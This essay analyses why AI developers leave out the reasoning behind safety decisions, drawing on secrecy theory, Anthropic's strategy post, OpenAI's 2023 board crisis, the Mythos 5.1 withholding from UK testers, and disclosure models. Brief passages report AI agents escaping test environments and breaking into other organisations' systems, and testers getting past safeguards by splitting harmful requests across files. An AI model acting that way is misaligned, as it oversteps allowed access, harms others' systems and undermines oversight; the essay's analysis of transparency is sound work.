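Sagar argues that the public can't assess the harm of disclosure without seeing the information, so it usually leaves that judgment to the officials it wanted to check. He compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* describes the same difficulty in business, where it is hard to know whether a trade secret deserves protection without revealing it.

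Cofone and Strandburg conclude that nobody should take such claims at face value. They suggest starting with information that can be disclosed with little downside, such as how an algorithm's errors fall across different groups, and demanding more if the pattern looks wrong. A decision to release a model has no such error rate, so a security breach or a missed commitment might prompt closer questions instead.

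Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, makes a distinction that narrows the problem. A secret is *shallow* when outsiders know that someone is denying them a particular piece of information, and *deep* when a small group also hides the fact that it is hiding something. Most arguments for secrecy support only the shallow kind. Everybody knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, for instance, and this doesn't seem to stop them from speaking frankly. (Whether committees in general reason better in private is a separate, empirical question.)

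Deep secrets do extra harm. Outsiders who could have pointed out a mistake don't know there is anything to comment on. An unhappy insider has fewer people to argue with, and so may be more likely to leak the whole secret. When the secret comes out, people feel more deceived. Pozen offers these as predictions from theory and admits that they would be very hard to test. If he is right, the harm from publishing will often justify a developer in withholding details, but seldom in hiding that it made a decision or what sort of reason it had.

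### Kant's publicity test

In "Perpetual Peace" (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its *maxim* is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is a principle on which someone acts, such as "I will break agreements when they become burdensome". Kant thought that if a ruler couldn't announce a maxim without provoking everyone's resistance and so defeating its purpose, that resistance could only come from the injustice with which the maxim threatened everyone.

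Kant's test doesn't require the ruler to announce anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Kant had in mind an ideal, rational public, and that his test allows secret actions and undisclosed motives. Failing the test shows that a maxim is unjust, but passing it doesn't show that the maxim is just.

One of Kant's examples resembles the disputes about AI developers. A state has promised to help another, then finds that it can survive only by breaking the promise. Its ruler argues that he made the promise as a sovereign, who answers to nobody, and may cancel it as an official, who answers to the state. Kant wrote that if the ruler announced this reasoning in advance, other states would avoid allying with him or would band together against him.

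Kant's publicity test has well-known counterexamples. Police planning a raid on the mafia can't announce the date, because the criminals would hide, but the raid isn't unjust. A despot with enough power, on the other hand, can announce an appalling plan and still carry it out. Kant recognized this second problem. He observed that a ruler with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans, so he did not take passing the test to show that a plan is just.

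Whether a maxim passes the test also depends on its wording. "The police will raid this house on Tuesday" fails, while "the police may carry out unannounced raids" passes. The philosopher David Luban, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, pointed out that the more specific a maxim is, the more likely it is to fail. Kant gave no rule for how general a maxim should be, so people can often pass the test by wording their maxims vaguely.

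Luban also suggested a revision, under which a plan that publicity would wreck is suspect only if the people who would wreck it have, at least in part, morally good grounds for doing so. For example, the mafia has no such grounds for dodging the police, but a state has excellent grounds for refusing to ally with a promise-breaker.

### Second-order publicity

In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a conflict within democracy, which needs openness to hold officials to account but also needs some policies that wouldn't work if they were public. He proposed *second-order publicity*, which means publicly justifying the rule about what stays secret without revealing the secrets. For example, a legislature can debate whether the police may carry out unannounced raids without disclosing when a raid will happen.

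Sagar quotes the conditions that Thompson set out in an earlier book with Amy Gutmann. Officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself or the fact that the details are secret. Citizens must have a chance to judge the policy beforehand and to review the details after officials have carried it out.

This partly solves the wording problem, because the rule on secrecy must itself be public. It also replaces Kant's imaginary audience with a real one. A powerful company could still announce a bad rule and ignore the protests, but people would at least know what to protest.

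Sagar objects that explaining why something is secret can give part of it away, and that the secret-keeper decides when this is the case. When he wrote, US governments had refused for half a century to release even the most general information about their intelligence budget. A former Director of Central Intelligence told Congress that releasing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that this debate would soon reveal the details.

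Thompson accepted part of this. Pozen quotes his concession that in some cases second-order publicity for a policy "would destroy its first-order efficacy". Thompson gave no examples, so Pozen supplied two: a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader, and a health agency that briefly says nothing about a new virus to avoid causing panic before it knows how serious the outbreak is.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that an action that would otherwise be wrong may be right if done in secret, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. An executive who believed that humanity's future depended on their company winning the AI race might reason the same way. Outsiders could not tell that executive from one who was hiding things for profit.

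### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer promises to pause training if a model becomes able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Legislators relax, and some researchers take jobs at the company because of the promise. The executives have privately agreed that if a model ever gains that ability, they will rewrite the promise before it takes effect.

Their maxim is to gain trust by making a promise, then withdraw the promise when it starts to constrain them. Announcing this plan would defeat it at once, since the legislators and researchers would stop relying on the promise. They would be right to stop, which means the plan fails Kant's test even with Luban's repair. The plan also closely resembles Kant's example of the ruler and his ally.

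The executives could publicly describe their maxim more favorably, as "we update our policies as we learn more". But they aren't acting on that principle, because they plan to change the promise whether or not they learn anything. Second-order publicity would expose the difference in advance by requiring the developer to publish, next to the promise, the grounds for changing it, who decides, and how much notice the developer will give. A developer that wrote that it might drop the pause whenever competitors refused to pause would deceive nobody, though people would give its promise less weight.

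Both standards miss some cases. A developer that nobody could do without might, like a despot, announce its plan openly and lose nothing, and outsiders would be in as much danger as before. A developer that made a promise sincerely and later changed its mind never acted on the deceitful maxim, but when it revises the promise, outsiders can't tell it from a developer that planned to do so all along.

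Suppose another developer discovers a short series of innocent-looking questions that gets its model to design a dangerous virus. The developer invents a training method that fixes the problem. But anyone who read a description of the method could work out the questions and try them on other companies' models, so the developer keeps the method secret. The method is an *information hazard*, meaning that spreading true information about it creates a risk.

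If the developer announced exactly what it was hiding and why, it would defeat its own purpose, so its secrecy fails Kant's test on a crude reading. Luban's revision of the test gives a more sensible result, because the people who would exploit the announcement have no more justification than the mafia has. The developer could also safely publish a general rule that a rational public would probably accept, such as that it withholds safety methods whose description would help someone cause mass deaths, but shares them with a government laboratory and other affected companies.

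A developer might tell attackers where to look just by admitting that it is withholding a method for a particular model. US agencies have a similar problem when confirming that a document exists would reveal what is in it, and the law lets them refuse to confirm or deny its existence, which is called a *Glomar response*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this response is compatible with Kant's test if the public can debate the legitimate grounds for refusal and there are procedural checks. A developer could adopt a similar rule before it had anything to hide, and then give the same answer every time someone asked.

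But hiding the method leaves other companies' models vulnerable to the same questions until those companies get the fix. A developer could also cite the same rule just to keep a useful technique from its rivals, so someone independent would need to read the method and confirm that the danger is real.

### What remains if a premise fails

If private disclosure can be enough, contrary to premise 3, the developer still owes its full reasons to someone who represents the people at risk and can do something about a mistake. It should also publish who the reviewers are, who appoints and pays them, what they may see, and whether they can stop the decision or publicly disagree with it. Otherwise outsiders have no more reason to trust the reviewers than the developer. This duty is weaker than a duty to publish the reasons, because the public can judge only whether the reviewers are fit for the job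 and has to take the reasoning on trust.

If the drawbacks of publishing are too great, contrary to premise 4, the developer can usually still disclose that it made a decision, the kind of reason behind it, and the rule under which it is withholding the rest. It can publish the rest when the danger has passed. A company that pauses training over a security flaw could say so immediately and describe the flaw after fixing it.

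Both premises fail for the virus questions. The developer still owes the public a published rule on secrecy and an independent reader who confirms that the developer is applying it honestly. In the rare case where even publishing the rule would reveal the secret, the developer should at least write down its reasons at the time and leave them with someone who can publish them later. Without that record, nobody could judge whether the secrecy was necessary.

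## Why developers leave reasoning out: length, time, law and hostile readers

Explanations take up space and staff time. Lawyers worry about them, critics pick out the worst sentence, and rivals may learn from them (which needs its own discussion). These are ordinary reasons to say less, and some are good, but they don't all justify leaving out the same amount. Limited space is a reason to shorten an explanation, for example, while a lawsuit may be a reason to leave out one fact and publish the rest.

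### Lack of space

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), its main early statement of strategy, Anthropic promised to "briefly summarize" its approach to safety research and "some of the reasoning behind it". It did not say why it would give only some of the reasoning. Most readers will assume that the rest would have made the post too long, so Anthropic benefits from the excuse of length without having to state it. One document can't show how often developers rely on this excuse, or how often they state it outright.

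Anthropic's decision to build powerful models despite being so worried about AI was the one that most needed explaining, and the company gave four reasons for it. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who have them can gather convincing evidence of the danger.

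Anthropic then admitted that safety research of this kind might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It called this trade-off "a balancing act" central to its strategic decisions. It did not say how much acceleration it would accept, or what would show that it had accepted too much. A critic of the strategy would most likely disagree with the company on these points.

The post does describe one past decision. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It was now releasing Claude because the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. This implies a limit on how far ahead of other public models a release may be, but Anthropic didn't state one. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader reported hearing a fuller version from an employee. The company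 wanted to stay near the front so that its research was relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. The reader thought this might be reasonable but had trouble reconciling it with the release, because Claude seemed to be ahead of publicly available models. This is only one person's memory of a conversation, but if it is accurate, the strategy was short enough to state in one sentence and an outsider still had to know an employee to learn it.

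Anthropic also described three scenarios, in which making advanced AI safe turns out to be easy, difficult but possible, or practically impossible. It did not say how likely it thought each one was. When someone asked in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an Anthropic employee didn't want to give an official answer. The employee said that some colleagues were very pessimistic and others optimistic, but that staff views averaged out to roughly equal weight on each scenario because there was so little evidence.

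That answer takes two or three sentences, so length is a poor explanation for leaving it out of the post. The company more likely had no agreed view to publish. That is a reasonable ground for not publishing a probability, and a company can say that its staff disagree.

A month after the post appeared, Andy Matuschak used a page of public notes, *Anthropic*, to list what he found missing. Anthropic had not discussed its own incentives or those of its founders, funders and employees, although he thought all of them would face enormous pressure to move faster. It had not explained why other developers would pay attention to its safety research, or how it would deal with governments. He also asked why anyone should trust Anthropic, and why outsiders shouldn't campaign for a complete halt to its work. He called the company's trust in Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought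 $500 million of its shares and then collapsed, a terrible decision. The post did not address what this implied about the company's judgement.

Some of this criticism is too harsh. Matuschak wrote that Anthropic seemed to ignore deliberate misuse completely, but the post lists intentional misuse among the main risks if AI proves easy to make safe. The post also partly answers the question about trust, because Anthropic said it planned to make commitments outsiders could understand and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

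The complaint about incentives is stronger. Anthropic described six research directions, some of them in several paragraphs, but the closest it came to discussing its own incentives was admitting that working on AI might bias its forecasts. Lack of space doesn't explain that choice, although Anthropic may just have considered incentives a subject for another post.

### When a summary is enough

Length is a partly valid excuse for leaving out reasoning. Few people finish a long corporate document, and fifty pages may leave them with a worse idea of the main reason than one page would. Arguments about AI strategy also rest on many background assumptions. Whether Anthropic was right to release Claude in 2023 depends on how fast AI will progress, how hard it is to make safe, and whether one company's release speeds up the others. A reader who rejects an early assumption may find the rest of the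 argument irrelevant, even if the company explains it carefully.

A partial explanation can also mislead people more than no explanation. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Out of context, this sentence about publishing research sounds like a policy about which models the company will build. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by adding a sentence on whether it applied the same principle to the models it built. So the risk that a partial explanation will mislead people is often a reason to write slightly more.

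When a developer implies that it left out its reasoning to keep a document short, readers can check whether it published that reasoning elsewhere, such as in an appendix, a linked page or a later document. If it hasn't done so after, say, a year, length was probably not the reason.

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published an in-depth account of most of its grants. When it decided not to write one, it linked to a page called *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* to explain the decision. A general page can't cover what was special about a particular grant, but the link showed readers that the account had been left out on purpose.

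Anthropic's post does fairly well on this test. Its footnotes contain reasoning that would have cluttered the main text, including the estimate that broadly human-level AI was more than 10% likely within a decade. Anthropic also noted there that it was leaving out the details behind its computing figures. In another footnote, it supported its case for building large models by arguing that some safety research needs more than outside access to them. The footnotes don't cover the founders' incentives or the company's effect on other developers, but some of the missing reasoning came later. In September 2023 Anthropic published the commitments it had promised, in the first version of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued in public that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by setting standards that its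 competitors feel pressure to copy. That argument addresses Matuschak's question about other developers, whether or not it answers it well.

An account written later is weaker evidence of the original reasoning, because its writers know how the decision turned out. A company that has to be brief when it announces a decision could write the full explanation at the same time, date it, and publish it later.

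### Staff time and review

Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, explained why Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded, was going to publish less even though openness was one of its core values. The organisation had changed how it prepared its write-ups. The new process was more efficient overall but made sharing information take more work, presumably because staff now had to produce a public version separately. Open Philanthropy still saw major benefits in openness but thought it could get similar ones "with less volume". Its main goal was to help people understand the big picture and the reasons for its major choices.

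AI developers could adopt the same goal. Few people need a detailed case for every grant or every small change to a model, but a developer makes only a few safety-relevant decisions a year that are large enough to cause a public dispute. Suppose it makes six, and explaining each one takes two people two weeks. That is 24 weeks of work, or about half of one person's year. These figures are invented, but the work could take many times longer and still be a small amount for a company with thousands of employees.

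Getting a statement approved is probably a bigger obstacle than writing it, since lawyers, security staff and the communications team may all need to sign off. These reviewers have little reason to keep a useful but risky sentence, because they get little credit for it and can be blamed if it causes trouble. They are most likely to cut sentences that admit a downside or say what would change the company's decision, because critics can most easily quote those against the company later. An executive who wants to keep those sentences may have to insist on them personally.

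Lack of time is a better excuse for an individual than for a company. In 2025 an Anthropic employee replied on LessWrong to a long essay arguing that the company's founders had sped up AI while claiming to put safety first. The employee said that many of its factual claims were wrong and regretted not having the time or energy to respond in more detail. They added that they still strongly disagreed and that their views were detailed and based partly on a lot of non-public information.

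An employee who replies to a critic on a forum isn't obliged to spend an evening explaining their reasoning, and can't reveal company secrets to win an argument. But readers can't do much with a reply that leaves the reasoning out. They learn only that an insider disagrees with a critic of the company, which they would have expected anyway.

The employee had also mentioned some written conditions under which they would quit, and another commenter asked what these were. The employee didn't want to give the full list but offered a sample, including a severe or wilful violation of the RSP and abolishing, without a good replacement, the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. This answer was also short, but readers could check the conditions against later events. Commenters soon did, asking whether the company's later rewriting of the RSP counted as a violation.

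The company has the duty to explain its decisions, and it can pay someone to do it. If busy employees have to defend those decisions on forums in their spare time, the company probably hasn't given anyone that job.

### Legal exposure

Lawyers often advise a client in a dispute to say little. California is suing OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. If the company published a memo showing that executives had considered the chance of such an incident and gone ahead, the state's lawyers could quote it. Keeping the memo private would give the company only limited protection, since a court can often order it to hand the memo over. The company could avoid that risk by writing nothing down, but then its own board would know less.

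On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. By the 22nd, the company had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

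The directors had legal reasons to be careful. Accusing a named person of dishonesty can lead to a defamation claim, and giving specific examples can expose the colleagues who supplied them. Directors also owe confidentiality to their organisation. But they were asking employees and investors to accept a drastic decision without evidence, and few of those people knew them well enough to trust them without it.

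Outsiders couldn't tell whether this was a decision about safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. Two months later Helen Toner, a former director, said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. All three accounts could be true, because a board that can't rely on what it hears about safety has a safety problem even if it doesn't object to any particular product.

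Toner also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, they could have said this in their original statement without exposing an informant, because it was their own experience, and truth is a defence to defamation in US law. The directors had good legal grounds for withholding names and documents, but much weaker grounds for giving no example. An example might not have saved their decision, because employees stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many might have backed Altman whatever the board said.

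### Securities rules before a share listing

When a company is about to sell shares to the public, US securities law limits how it may promote them outside its prospectus, the document that describes the offer to investors. The restrictions continue for a short time after the sale, which is why Anthropic still had a quiet period after its listing in November 2026.

These rules generally still let a company release factual information about its business if it has regularly released the same kind of information before, in a similar way, and intends it for customers and other non-investors. For a company new to the stock market, this protection doesn't cover forecasts. A developer that has always published its test results could therefore keep doing so fairly safely. It would have to be more careful about saying what would make it release a delayed model, since that is a statement about its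 future business. Its lawyers would also worry about a claim that it delayed the model because it is more careful than its competitors, since that could pass for advertising.

A developer that starts explaining its decisions years before a stock market listing has more freedom to continue than one that starts the month before. The quiet period around a listing is also temporary, so it will no longer be a good excuse if Anthropic still hasn't explained a decision from autumn 2026 by the middle of 2027.

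### Hostile readers

Some people who sympathise with Anthropic argue that its critics punish it for being open. In the LessWrong dispute about whether the company had committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, one commenter said it would be nice if Anthropic clarified its position, but didn't blame it for keeping quiet, given how adversarially people had treated the information it did release. The thread also includes a complaint that critics had made a song about Anthropic's remark that it didn't wish to advance AI capabilities, a line they had taken out of context from a blog post.

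Developers have a perverse incentive to leave out their reasoning. A company that explains itself gives its critics something to quote, which makes it easier to attack than a rival that publishes nothing. If most of the criticism falls on the more open company, both may decide to say less. Open Philanthropy mentioned a related problem in 2016, when it had begun to work on controversial subjects. Public statements on these subjects could harm its programmes, for instance by making it harder to get good feedback from the people who knew most about an issue.

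Another commenter replied that Anthropic must share its reasoning regardless of how people react, and that if its actions upset people, it has more reason to give an accurate account. The company does seem to owe people this. It is fair for people to object to a decision because it endangers them. If developers could stay silent whenever they expected people to react badly, they would never have to explain their most controversial decisions.

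Pressing the point may not make developers more open. The same commenter wrote that Anthropic should be grateful for criticism, and an opponent answered that demands for gratitude tend to backfire between people. In the opponent's experience, trust breaks down when each side repeatedly hurts the other in small ways and eventually gives up. The opponent thought that productive criticism had to be more specific. Critics could, for example, attack a bad reason without mocking the company for stating it. The company can publish an explanation and answer only the serious objections.

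### Embarrassment

Developers are unlikely to say that they left something out because it made them look bad, so outsiders can only infer it, and they should be slow to do so from a single document. They have better grounds if the omissions all favour the company. Suppose a system card devotes a page to each of three safety tests that a model passed, but mentions a fourth only as "ongoing" although the model has already failed it twice. Describing the fourth test would have taken no more space or legal review than describing the others.

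Several of the omissions that Matuschak found in Anthropic's post also favour the company, including those about its founders' incentives and its dealings with FTX. But Anthropic doesn't always withhold embarrassing information. It acknowledged in the same post that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and it has since admitted that its agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

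Avoiding embarrassment can justify leaving out the name of an employee who made a mistake, but not the mistake itself, which may be what the people at risk most need to know.

### Anthropic's decision not to give a model to UK testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. It had not let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models with developers' agreement, examine the model before release, and it explained this decision so briefly that outsiders had to guess at the reason. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of such tests, and that similar US organisations did get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described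 fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI in future.

Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It added that it was working with the US government to offer the model to more US and foreign partners as soon as possible. It declined to say more to the Financial Times, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

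The first statement describes the decision without explaining it. AISI wasn't in the set because it isn't a US organisation, but readers wanted to know why Anthropic had limited the set to US organisations. The second statement hints that the US government had a say in the decision and suggests when the decision might change. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story, says that Anthropic gave no explanation, which is mostly accurate.

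Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but couldn't confirm it. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects this request with models the companies launched on 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Mint writes that Anthropic appears to have complied with the request for Mythos 5.1, but neither the company nor the White House has confirmed that it covered that model.

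Anthropic had reason to take such a request seriously. In June the US government had imposed export controls on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and the company had to shut both down. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that when the government began to relent two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with it on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the government had lifted the controls by 30 June and that the company was coordinating with the government to widen access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's September statement described this coordination in almost the same words, so readers couldn't tell whether the company was following a new order or a voluntary arrangement left over from June.

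The evidence for other motives is much weaker. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so its lawyers may have wanted it to say little. AISI had also recently described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, and a suspicious reader might think the company wanted to avoid another critical report. Nothing in the news coverage supports this, and a request from the White House is a better explanation. If there was such a request, Anthropic could have ended the speculation by saying that the US government wanted to finish its own review first. If it wasn't free to say so, it could at least have said that it couldn't discuss the reason.

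A senior US official explained the request to Politico by saying that these are American companies and that this has been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but Bloomberg called it a change of policy. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. US agencies may have already finished testing Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. The companies could settle this by publishing when they gave each model to each government, which would reveal nothing about how the models work.

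## What rivals could learn from a published rationale

A developer's rivals can read everything it tells the public. Suppose a developer publishes its reasons for holding back a new model until March. A new way of training on long projects has enabled the model to finish a week-long software job alone. Outside testers got past its safeguards by splitting a harmful request across several files. The company puts the chance of a serious cyberattack in the first year at 2%, which it considers too high, and it expects no competitor to release anything comparable before the summer.

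This short explanation reveals a training method, a capability level, a schedule, a security weakness, a risk estimate and a view about strategy. A *proprietary cost* is what a company loses because rivals can use the information it discloses. For this developer, that cost would be high for some parts of the explanation and almost zero for others.

### Who could use each part, and for how long

Rivals would gain the most from the training method, because they could use it on their own models. Publishing it wouldn't end the developer's lead at once, because copying an idea takes time and effort. As Nick Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the originator may therefore be the only one using a freely available idea for a while. Secrecy wouldn't preserve the lead forever either. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, cites a finding that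 open-source language models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks. The figure is getting old and covers whole models instead of single methods, but it suggests that many technical secrets lose most of their value within about a year.

The developer can explain the delay without describing the method. Rivals would still learn where to look if it said only that a new way of training on long projects has worked, but this hint is much less useful to them than the method itself. The hint probably also loses its value sooner, since staff who change employers take ideas of this kind with them.

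A rival that learns what the model can do also learns how far behind it is, and may speed up its work. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities would also help a government see exactly when to step in to keep control of advanced AI, which might make it more likely to nationalise the leading projects. A developer that feared this could withhold the information and say it was doing so because of competitors. Capability information loses most of its commercial value when the model is released, because anyone can then test it. This doesn't happen if the company keeps the model for internal use.

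If a published rationale reveals that a model is due for release in March, rivals can plan their own launches around that date and customers can decide whether to wait. The date is no longer useful to them after the release, so a developer worried only about revealing its schedule could publish the full rationale on release day.

The trick with the split files is more useful to attackers than to rivals. It stays dangerous until the developer fixes the problem, and possibly for longer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review that the state's governor requested, notes that a method of getting past one language model's safeguards often works on many others.

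Rivals can do little with the 2% estimate. Their sales staff might quote it, but it won't help them train models. Journalists, regulators and opposing lawyers would find it more useful, and could use it for years. Competition is therefore not a good reason to word the estimate carefully, though the company may have other good reasons to do so.

The forecast about competitors reveals what the company assumes about them, and a rival secretly about to launch could exploit a mistaken forecast. Views about strategy can stay useful to rivals for years because companies change them slowly. If the developer added that it would release the model early if a rival overtook it, a hostile rival would know how to provoke an early release. A rival that also wanted to slow down would learn that it could do so without losing its place. Bostrom generally welcomes openness about values, goals and governance,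 partly because it may build trust and reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety for competitive advantage.

The developer could cut most of this material and still explain its decision. It could say that it is delaying the model because testers got past its safeguards against cyberattacks, that it considers a 2% chance of a serious attack in the first year too high, and that it will release the model once a new group of testers fails to get past the safeguards. This version leaves out the method, the date, the trick and the forecast, but a critic could still dispute the threshold or the choice of test. The model's capability is harder to leave out, because the delay makes no sense unless readers know that the model is good enough at hacking to be dangerous.

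### Proprietary costs and information hazards

Developers often cite competition and safety together, as OpenAI did when it withheld details of GPT-4. The two concerns differ in who could be hurt by disclosure. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of a company's future cash flows, so the company bears the loss. An information hazard, such as the questions that produce a virus design, can hurt anyone. The March date is proprietary but endangers nobody, whereas the trick with the split files endangers many people and would be of little commercial use to a competitor.

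A disclosure that hurts the developer may even benefit everyone else. If rivals copy a better safeguard that the developer has published, it loses a selling point, but more people use safe models. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques unambiguously good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He is less sure about a general rule forcing developers to give away their ideas, because they might invest less in finding new ones. That worry barely applies to publishing a rationale, which can usually leave the ideas out.

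A developer can't always contain an information hazard by telling only trusted competitors. Limiting news of its progress to them doesn't help if the danger is that they will cut corners to catch up.

### Why outsiders should be suspicious of silence

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that companies with good news find it hard to stay quiet. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, notes from Stanford University, Smith derives this result and its two best-known exceptions for managers who want a high share price. The same reasoning can also apply to AI developers.

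In a simple model, each developer's rationale has a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows this quality and can't fake it, and outsiders would recognise it immediately if they read the rationale. Each developer wants outsiders to rate its rationale as highly as possible. Outsiders understand all this, and they assume that an unpublished rationale has the average quality of all the unpublished ones.

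Suppose publishing has no drawbacks and only developers above 0.8 do it. The silent developers lie between 0 and 0.8, so outsiders credit them with the midpoint, 0.4. Any silent developer above 0.4 would then do better by publishing. Once those developers have published, outsiders credit the rest with only 0.2, so those above 0.2 publish too. The same happens at any cut-off *T* above zero, because outsiders credit silent developers with *T*/2 and a developer just below *T* gains by publishing. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until every developer has published except the very worst, which has nothing to gain or lose.

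Publishing always has some downside for real developers, so it would be unfair for outsiders to assume that a developer that stays silent had the worst possible reasons. That assumption would be justified if publishing had no downside, and it is fairly reasonable when the information is harmless, such as the reason for a launch date that has already passed.

### Silence when publishing has a cost

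Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, added a fixed cost of publishing in 1983. The cost, *c*, can stand for what a company loses to its rivals. A developer with a rationale of quality *x* now ends up with *x* − *c* if it publishes. If it stays silent it gets the average of the silent developers, which is *T*/2 as before. A developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

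With a cost of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.2, so four in five developers publish and outsiders value the others' rationales at 0.1. The cut-off rises to 0.6 at a cost of 0.3 and to 1 at a cost of 0.5, where every developer stays silent. At that point, even a developer with a perfect rationale would get only 0.5 from publishing, after subtracting the cost. It gets the same by staying silent, because outsiders assign silent developers the average for all developers, which is 0.5.

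So a developer can truthfully cite competitive secrecy and still deserve suspicion. When the harm from rivals would be 0.1, a silent developer must have a rationale worth less than 0.2, since any developer with a better one would have published despite the harm. Outsiders can learn nothing about quality from silence only when the harm is at least 0.5, which is as much as a developer would lose by falling from a perfect reputation to an average one. Publishing a full account of a training method might do that much harm, but explaining why the company delayed a launch seldom would.

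Outsiders can't observe the cost, however, and a developer benefits if they overestimate it. Suppose they believe it is 0.5, and so assume a silent developer's rationale is worth 0.5, but one developer's true cost is only 0.1. That developer will publish only if its rationale is better than 0.6. If everyone had a cost of 0.1 and outsiders knew it, the developer would publish any rationale better than 0.2. A developer with mediocre reasons therefore wants people to think that explanations in general reveal valuable secrets.

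Tran argues that under the European Union's AI Act, companies can invoke trade-secret protection with minimal evidence, and that their secrecy in practice works as a competitive asset. Outsiders can ask a developer which part of the explanation a rival could use, how the rival would use it, and how long it would remain useful. A company with a real secret should be able to answer these questions without revealing the secret.

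### Silence when some developers cannot speak

Ronald Dye explained silence differently in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed his model in 1988. In their version publishing is free, but some managers have no information to publish and can't prove that they have none. Smith notes that the model also covers managers who know something but have no credible way to convey it. Applied to AI developers, it would cover one that a court has ordered to keep quiet and one whose executives never settled on a reason.

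Take 200 developers, of which 100 can't speak. Outsiders can't tell which ones. The rationales of those 100 have an average quality of 0.5, because nothing about their quality decided whether they could speak. Of the other 100, those below the cut-off *T* stay silent. There are 100*T* of them, with an average of *T*/2. The average quality of all the silent developers is therefore

(0.5 + *T*²/2) / (1 + *T*).

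Since publishing is free, a developer at the cut-off must have exactly this quality. Setting the expression equal to *T* gives *T*² + 2*T* = 1, so *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Roughly 41 developers that could explain themselves keep quiet and let people assume that they can't. Outsiders who excuse a silent developer because it probably couldn't explain itself will be right about 71% of the time.

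The developers with weak reasons gain by staying silent, but this leads outsiders to credit those that really can't speak with 0.41 instead of 0.5. Both the public and the developers under orders would be better off if the orders could be confirmed. A government could, for example, confirm that it had told a company to keep quiet without saying what about. If so many developers proved they couldn't speak that only one in ten of the rest was in the same position, the cut-off would fall to about 0.24 by the same calculation.

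### Where the disclosure models fit developers badly

These models assume that outsiders can trust whatever a company publishes. Smith suggests that auditors and the threat of lawsuits might keep companies honest. An auditor can check that a model failed a test, but can't easily check that the failure was the real reason for a delay, so a developer with poor reasons could publish better ones. Outsiders therefore have more reason to suspect a developer that withholds evidence than one that says nothing about its motives.

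The models also treat disclosure as all or nothing, but a developer can cut the sentences that would help rivals and publish the rest. Smith cites a study of conference calls in which managers sometimes refused to answer questions about amounts of money, places and times. The researchers attributed this to a reluctance to reveal proprietary information. Most rationales wouldn't need such details.

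Assuming a fixed cost of disclosure is another simplification. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) instead models companies whose disclosure costs rise with the amount of private information they have. That assumption may fit AI developers better, because a developer's best argument may rest on its most secret experiments.

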